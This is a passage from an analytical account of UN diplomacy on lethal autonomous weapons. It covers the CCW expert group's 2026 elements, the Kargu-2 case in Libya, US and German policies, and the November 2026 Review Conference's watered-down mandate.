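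The first prohibition addresses the fear of losing control, though two predictable weapons could still interact unpredictably. The second largely meets the dignity objection. Together with the limits on other weapons, the two prohibitions resemble the second of four possible outcomes Sauer described in 2016, in which states would allow autonomous weapons to attack only equipment.

States could agree on two tiers and still disagree about what belonged in each. In 2022 eight European countries, including France and Germany, proposed to outlaw weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. China called a weapon unacceptable if it was lethal, acted with no human involvement, could not be stopped, killed indiscriminately and kept evolving by itself. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so prohibiting it would restrict armies very little. Rosert and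 Sauer had noted signs since 2018 that China might support a ban only on using autonomous weapons, which would leave it free to develop them.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In March 2021, while diplomats argued over definitions, the United Nations panel monitoring the arms embargo on Libya reported what many journalists took to be the first autonomous attack on people. The panel wrote that retreating forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar came under attack in 2020 from drones or from "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish drone that circles over an area and dives onto its target with an explosive charge. According to the panel, users had programmed such weapons to attack without a data link to an operator.

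The panel established that Kargu-2 drones had reached Libya despite the embargo. It did not show that any of them had chosen a target by itself, and it did not identify anyone they had killed. It wrote that drones or autonomous weapons had "remotely engaged" the retreating soldiers, which could mean that people were steering them. The manufacturer said that an operator always has to order the attack.

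Libya is therefore weak evidence that autonomous killing had begun, but it illustrates how hard it would be to check a ban, because investigators can photograph a wrecked drone without learning which mode its software was in. Sauer had raised this difficulty in 2016 when he wrote of flipping a software switch.

### The Sixth Review Conference and its aftermath

Campaigners and many members hoped that the Sixth Review Conference, held from 13 to 17 December 2021, would open treaty negotiations. Russia opposed any new legal instrument, and India thought a treaty premature. The United States proposed a non-binding code of conduct, which it considered a better way to encourage responsible behaviour. Under the consensus rule, these objections were enough to block a negotiating mandate.

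Members settled for giving the GGE ten days of meetings in 2022 to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". The group could take into account "the example of existing protocols", which allowed the experts to discuss a protocol without obliging them to write one. *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’*, in World Politics Review, pointed out that opponents of landmines and of cluster munitions had each left the CCW after a single failed conference, while opponents of autonomous weapons had now stayed through two.

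The group received several proposals. The United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) records that eleven states, including Argentina, the Philippines and Nigeria, submitted a complete draft of a Protocol VI. The United States, the United Kingdom and four partners submitted principles and good practices, and Russia sent a paper on how existing international law applies.

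Procedure took up much of the time. The experts met informally on their last three days in March and did not adopt an agenda until 25 July. They discussed the proposals in formal session on 25 and 26 July, then spent the rest of the week on their report.

The experts' conclusions list the options that delegations had presented, from a binding treaty to no further legal measures, without choosing among them. The experts recognised the existing rules that states are responsible for their wrongful acts and that people who plan and carry out attacks must obey humanitarian law. The report's main recommendation was that the group "intensify" its work.

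In May 2023 the experts went a little further. They agreed that nobody may use an autonomous weapon that cannot comply with humanitarian law, which again repeated existing law. They also agreed that states should, where necessary, limit a weapon's targets, duration, area and scale of operation. These practical controls were similar to those of the Red Cross, but governments could decide for themselves when they were necessary.

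### Non-binding rules outside the CCW

The United States revised its own rules in January 2023. The Pentagon's new directive kept the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" and still required senior officials to give special approval for certain weapons. It also set up a working group to advise those officials and applied the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. But it dropped the special approval requirement for supervised weapons that target equipment to defend uncrewed vehicles. Sauer had objected that the appropriate level of human judgment might be none, and his objection applied to the new version as well.

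In February 2023 the United States also launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, and more than forty states had endorsed it by November. They promised to review weapons for legality, test systems properly, train the people who use them and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration does not ban any weapon or require a person to approve each attack. The February text called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the final version left this out. China, Russia and India did not endorse the declaration.

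The declaration is close to Sauer's third outcome, a non-binding code of practice, though it was made outside the CCW. It could improve the way careful armies build and test their weapons. It does little about escalation between rivals, because two of the United States' main military rivals did not join.

Sauer also turned to national rules. His *List of Publications* includes a 2022 article with Vanessa Vohs calling for a German directive on weapon autonomy. In July 2026 he published an article on proper rules for weapon autonomy, with a title beginning "Finally", and another with Vohs entitled "Bye bye, human in the loop", which refers to a person who must approve each attack. In both titles he welcomed new rules, probably the German armed forces' new AI policy.

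Under that policy, human control is not the same as human interaction, Eckert (2026) reported in *Autonome Waffen* for the German investigative outlet Correctiv. The German defence ministry told him that once a person had released a ship's defences, they could fight off missiles, drones or attack boats by themselves. It also said that weapons could, without further human interaction, lay down suppressing fire on enemy positions to rescue isolated soldiers.

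The ship example fits Sauer's frigate reasonably well, except that attack boats usually have crews. The example of suppressing fire is harder to reconcile with *Stepping back from the brink*, which accepted danger to human life from autonomous fire only as a rare exception, such as a ship's desperate self-defence, on the grounds that letting an algorithm decide to kill devalues life. Sauer continued to support human control that varies with the situation after he stopped calling for a ban, but Germany's examples show how broadly a government can interpret that idea.

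### The mandate of November 2023

CCW members met in Geneva in November 2023. Supporters of a treaty wanted a mandate to negotiate binding rules, while the United States, Russia and India still refused to commit to one. Members compromised by asking the GGE to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group was to complete this work, preferably before the end of 2025, and report to the Seventh Review Conference in 2026.

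The group had to draft the substance of an agreement for the first time, whereas the 2016 mandate had asked for little more than discussion. Treaty supporters could hope that a finished text would be hard to set aside. But the phrase "without prejudging its nature" meant the text could become a protocol or a voluntary code, and the experts still had to agree on every element by consensus.

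## From a draft text to the November 2026 Review Conference

The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired the GGE under its new mandate. In 2024 he merged governments' positions into a "rolling text", a draft of the elements, which he revised until September 2026. The experts met formally for ten days a year and treated no passage as final until they had agreed on all of them, so a government could still remove a sentence in the last week after accepting it for two years.

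The 18 December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) has five parts, covering what counts as an autonomous weapon, existing law, prohibitions and human control, precautions such as testing and legal reviews, and responsibility. In September 2025, Brazil had already declared on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was good enough to start negotiations. A year later, Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted more than 70 states that agreed. That August, the campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots (2026), had counted 66 CCW members among the supporters, a bare majority of the convention's 128 members at the time.

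### The elements of 4 September 2026

The experts adopted their final version by consensus on 4 September. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026), summarising the official papers in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず*, reports that the experts characterised an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator's intervention, and that can kill. They excluded cases in which the people who plan or carry out the attack choose the specific target and the timing.

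Shortly before the adoption, In den Bosch explained for the record how to read this, according to an automatic UN transcript. He said a system is judged by what it can do, and that the group had rejected proposals to judge it by its purpose or primary function. People may also choose a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation they have identified. If they choose only a category, and the weapon works out which objects belong to it, the weapon is autonomous.

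Under this definition, a sensor-fuzed artillery shell is autonomous when it searches an area for anything with a hot engine, but probably not when a commander fires it at a tank column he has located. A Phalanx gun that picks out incoming aircraft or missiles by itself also seems to qualify, since its defensive purpose makes no difference. The definition is much closer to the Pentagon's from 2012 than to the narrow class of weapons Sauer wanted to ban in 2016. Governments could accept such a broad definition because it has so few consequences.

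Under the elements, states should:

- operate these weapons under a responsible human chain of command;
- suitably limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the scale of an operation;
- make it possible, where feasible, to stop or disable the weapon;
- guard against biased data and AI models, and against operators who trust the machine too much.

Under the elements, as under the guiding principles of 2019, people remain responsible. The elements also call for "control and human judgement". When In den Bosch presented them to members a week later, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he described this requirement only as a way to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict. A government could reply that a weapon that reliably complies with the law needs little control. This wording does not support Rosert and Sauer's argument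 from dignity.

### What the experts left out

A paragraph in the December draft would have had states refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law. In den Bosch removed it on 3 September. In the session recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties that states already had. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the cut, though Brazil expected later talks to settle the matter.

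The loss of a second provision was probably more serious. The December draft prohibited the use of autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires, but this provision was dropped in the final session. The Red Cross had called it essential in August, in ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), and said after the session that it had broad support.

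The Red Cross had also asked for two additions that it did not get. One was a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The organization found it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawful killings, including of wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also feared that police forces and criminals would acquire them.

The other was a limit from earlier drafts that allowed autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A civilian bus is a lawful target while it carries soldiers, but unlike a tank, it may be full of civilians again by the time the weapon strikes.

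According to 日本時事新聞, the Red Cross concluded that the experts had failed to agree on the content of any prohibitions or restrictions and had confirmed only general principles of humanitarian law. That seems fair. The two-tier approach is still recognisable in the elements, but its first tier prohibits only what was already illegal.

Even so, some governments joined the consensus with reservations. Turkey said that the elements create no new obligations, and that "must" binds each state only as far as its existing treaties do. Turkey has not joined the 1977 protocol that requires legal reviews of new weapons. It added that human control need not be constant or direct, that a weapon may act autonomously within a mission a person has authorised, and that nobody should have to share source code or training data. It also opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding instrument.

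Russia told members a week later that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should decide for itself how to exercise human control. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced through deletions at the last minute and that another mandate for discussion would resolve nothing.

### The General Assembly

Treaty supporters also used the UN General Assembly, which includes states outside the CCW and decides by majority. Its resolutions cannot oblige states to join a treaty, but the votes on them show how isolated the treaty's opponents are. On 29 October 2026 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on CCW members to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China abstained.

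The vote shows that very few governments were willing to oppose negotiations openly. Because an "instrument" can also be voluntary, the vote does not mean that 163 governments want a binding treaty.

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had set 2026 as a deadline. The Associated Press describes it as a deadline for launching negotiations in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), carried by ABC News, although Guterres's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, recalled that he had hoped for a binding deal by then. In August, when it was too late to finish a treaty in 2026, Guterres and the president of the Red Cross, Mirjana Spoljaric, appealed to states to use the November conference to decide on negotiations.

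### Three proposals for the next mandate

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed the fastest schedule. They wanted the group to draft a protocol within a year and argued that it should settle the open questions during the negotiations instead of discussing them all again first.

On 23 October, Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the committee responsible for autonomous weapons, released a draft mandate that allowed an extra year. Magnus Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reported that the State Department declined to comment on the draft. Løvold writes a newsletter for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty.

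The United States answered on 4 November with a paper in favour of a non-binding document. It gave four reasons:

- Governments can revise such a document more easily as technology and military practice change.
- They can apply it immediately, without waiting for states to ratify it and for it to enter into force.
- Armies that use autonomous functions properly can reduce the danger to civilians.
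- Nobody has shown that autonomous weapons need new legal limits.

| | What the group would write | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Seven states** | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| **Peruvian chair** | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| **United States** | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| **What members adopted** | An instrument of undecided legal nature | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

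The first American reason is the most persuasive, since detailed rules about today's software could soon be out of date. The second, that a voluntary document would be quicker, fits badly with the timetable in the same paper. The United States asked for a five-year mandate, with a report to the next Review Conference in 2031, so its document would appear a year or two after the rival drafts of a protocol. States would still need time to ratify a protocol, but the voluntary document's advantage in speed is much smaller than it sounds.

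The third reason is a version of Arkin's argument, and it is a stronger objection to a total ban than to a two-tier treaty. The fourth does not address Sauer's point that lawful weapons could interact and escalate a conflict by accident, though a protocol would not do much to prevent that either if the United States and Russia stayed out.

### The conference of 16–21 November

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day of the conference, a Monday. The final document confirms that members never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure and could not formally review how the convention was working, but it does not identify who objected.

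Most delegations nevertheless wanted a treaty. By the middle of the week, the campaign Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in favour (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). This is the campaign's own figure, and some of the 98 may not be CCW members, since its August count also included non-members.

The decisive talks took place in private, and the detailed account of them comes from Løvold's newsletter, so it reflects the losing side's view. By his account, a clear majority backed a mandate to negotiate a protocol by 2028, but by Thursday evening every important phrase in it was in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday afternoon a "framework protocol" appeared on the screen, a term that hardly anyone could explain.

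Treaty supporters then gave way step by step during the night. The framework protocol became a plain protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that members would presume to be a protocol, and then the same instrument without that presumption. In the text at about two in the morning, members would still "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms, and its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had not authorised him to accept negotiations of any kind. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone.

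### What members adopted

The decision is dated 20 November, though the talks ran into the morning of the 21st. 日本時事新聞 reports its terms from the adopted version of the final document, CCW/CONF.VII/11. Members endorsed the September elements and told the GGE to write, by consensus, an instrument "without prejudging its nature". The instrument is to specify which principles and requirements of humanitarian law apply to autonomous weapons and how states should put them into practice. The group will also consider whether the law needs codifying or developing.

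They will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027, and report to the annual meeting of CCW members in 2028. Their report must recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether members should adopt it as a binding protocol.

Nakamitsu called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that it could also be seen as falling short. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, said it put the problem off for two more years. The Red Cross regretted that members had missed the chance to start negotiations at once, but saw the number of states that had wanted them as a strong signal.

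Nakamitsu has a point, because the previous mandate covered only elements of an instrument and this one covers the instrument itself. The change from "negotiate" to "elaborate" may also matter less than the night's drama suggests, since experts who must agree on every sentence of a text are in practice negotiating it. Losing the word "protocol" was worse for treaty supporters. If it had stayed, the United States and Russia could still have refused to adopt the result, but they would have had to reject a finished treaty in public. Now they can help write the text and then insist that it remain voluntary. Members have made no progress since November 2023 on whether the text should be legally binding, the question that divides governments most.

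### Autonomous weapons in use

Critics also thought two more years was too long because armies were not waiting. Nicole van Rooijen, director of Stop Killer Robots, said autonomous weapons technology, "including AI in the targeting cycle", had reached the battlefield.

Her statement covers both autonomous weapons and AI in the targeting cycle, which usually means software that sifts surveillance data and suggests targets while people decide whether and when to attack. Such software is not an autonomous weapon under the September elements, but it can still fail Article 36's test of meaningful human control if the people who approve its suggestions know little beyond what the screen shows them.

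There is less public evidence about weapons that select and attack targets on their own. ABC News cites activists who say that drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few conflict zones, and adds that such drones have not been widely deployed. The report does not identify the drones or the places, so the claim is as hard to check as the one about the Kargu-2 in Libya.

Older systems are easier to classify. The Harpy and air defences in automatic mode appear to fit the September characterisation, and armies had both long before 2016. The available reports do not support even a rough estimate of how often newer drones pick out vehicles or people without an operator.

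### Routes around consensus

Løvold concluded that states that want binding rules must now pursue them outside the CCW, as others did for landmines and cluster munitions. He did not name a government ready to lead such a process.

Conditions for negotiating a treaty outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons are better than they were in 2020, when Rosert and Sauer advised against leaving it. Austria was then the only EU member in favour of a ban. Belgium and Ireland have since joined it in proposing a protocol. Norway, which has experience from starting the cluster munitions process, called in October for "a strong negotiation mandate for prohibitions and regulations", though this was not an offer to host talks.

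The General Assembly could also open negotiations by majority vote, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. No state with nuclear weapons has joined that treaty, and a treaty on autonomous weapons might likewise fail to attract the states most able to build them. Russia has said it would consider talks in any other forum counterproductive.

Inside the CCW, supporters could still use the rule that lets a majority of members force a conference on a new protocol. The 66 members that Stop Killer Robots counted in August would be just enough. But those governments had said only that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, and some may not want to force a conference on the United States and Russia. Supporters would also have to decide whether to adopt a protocol by vote if consensus failed again.
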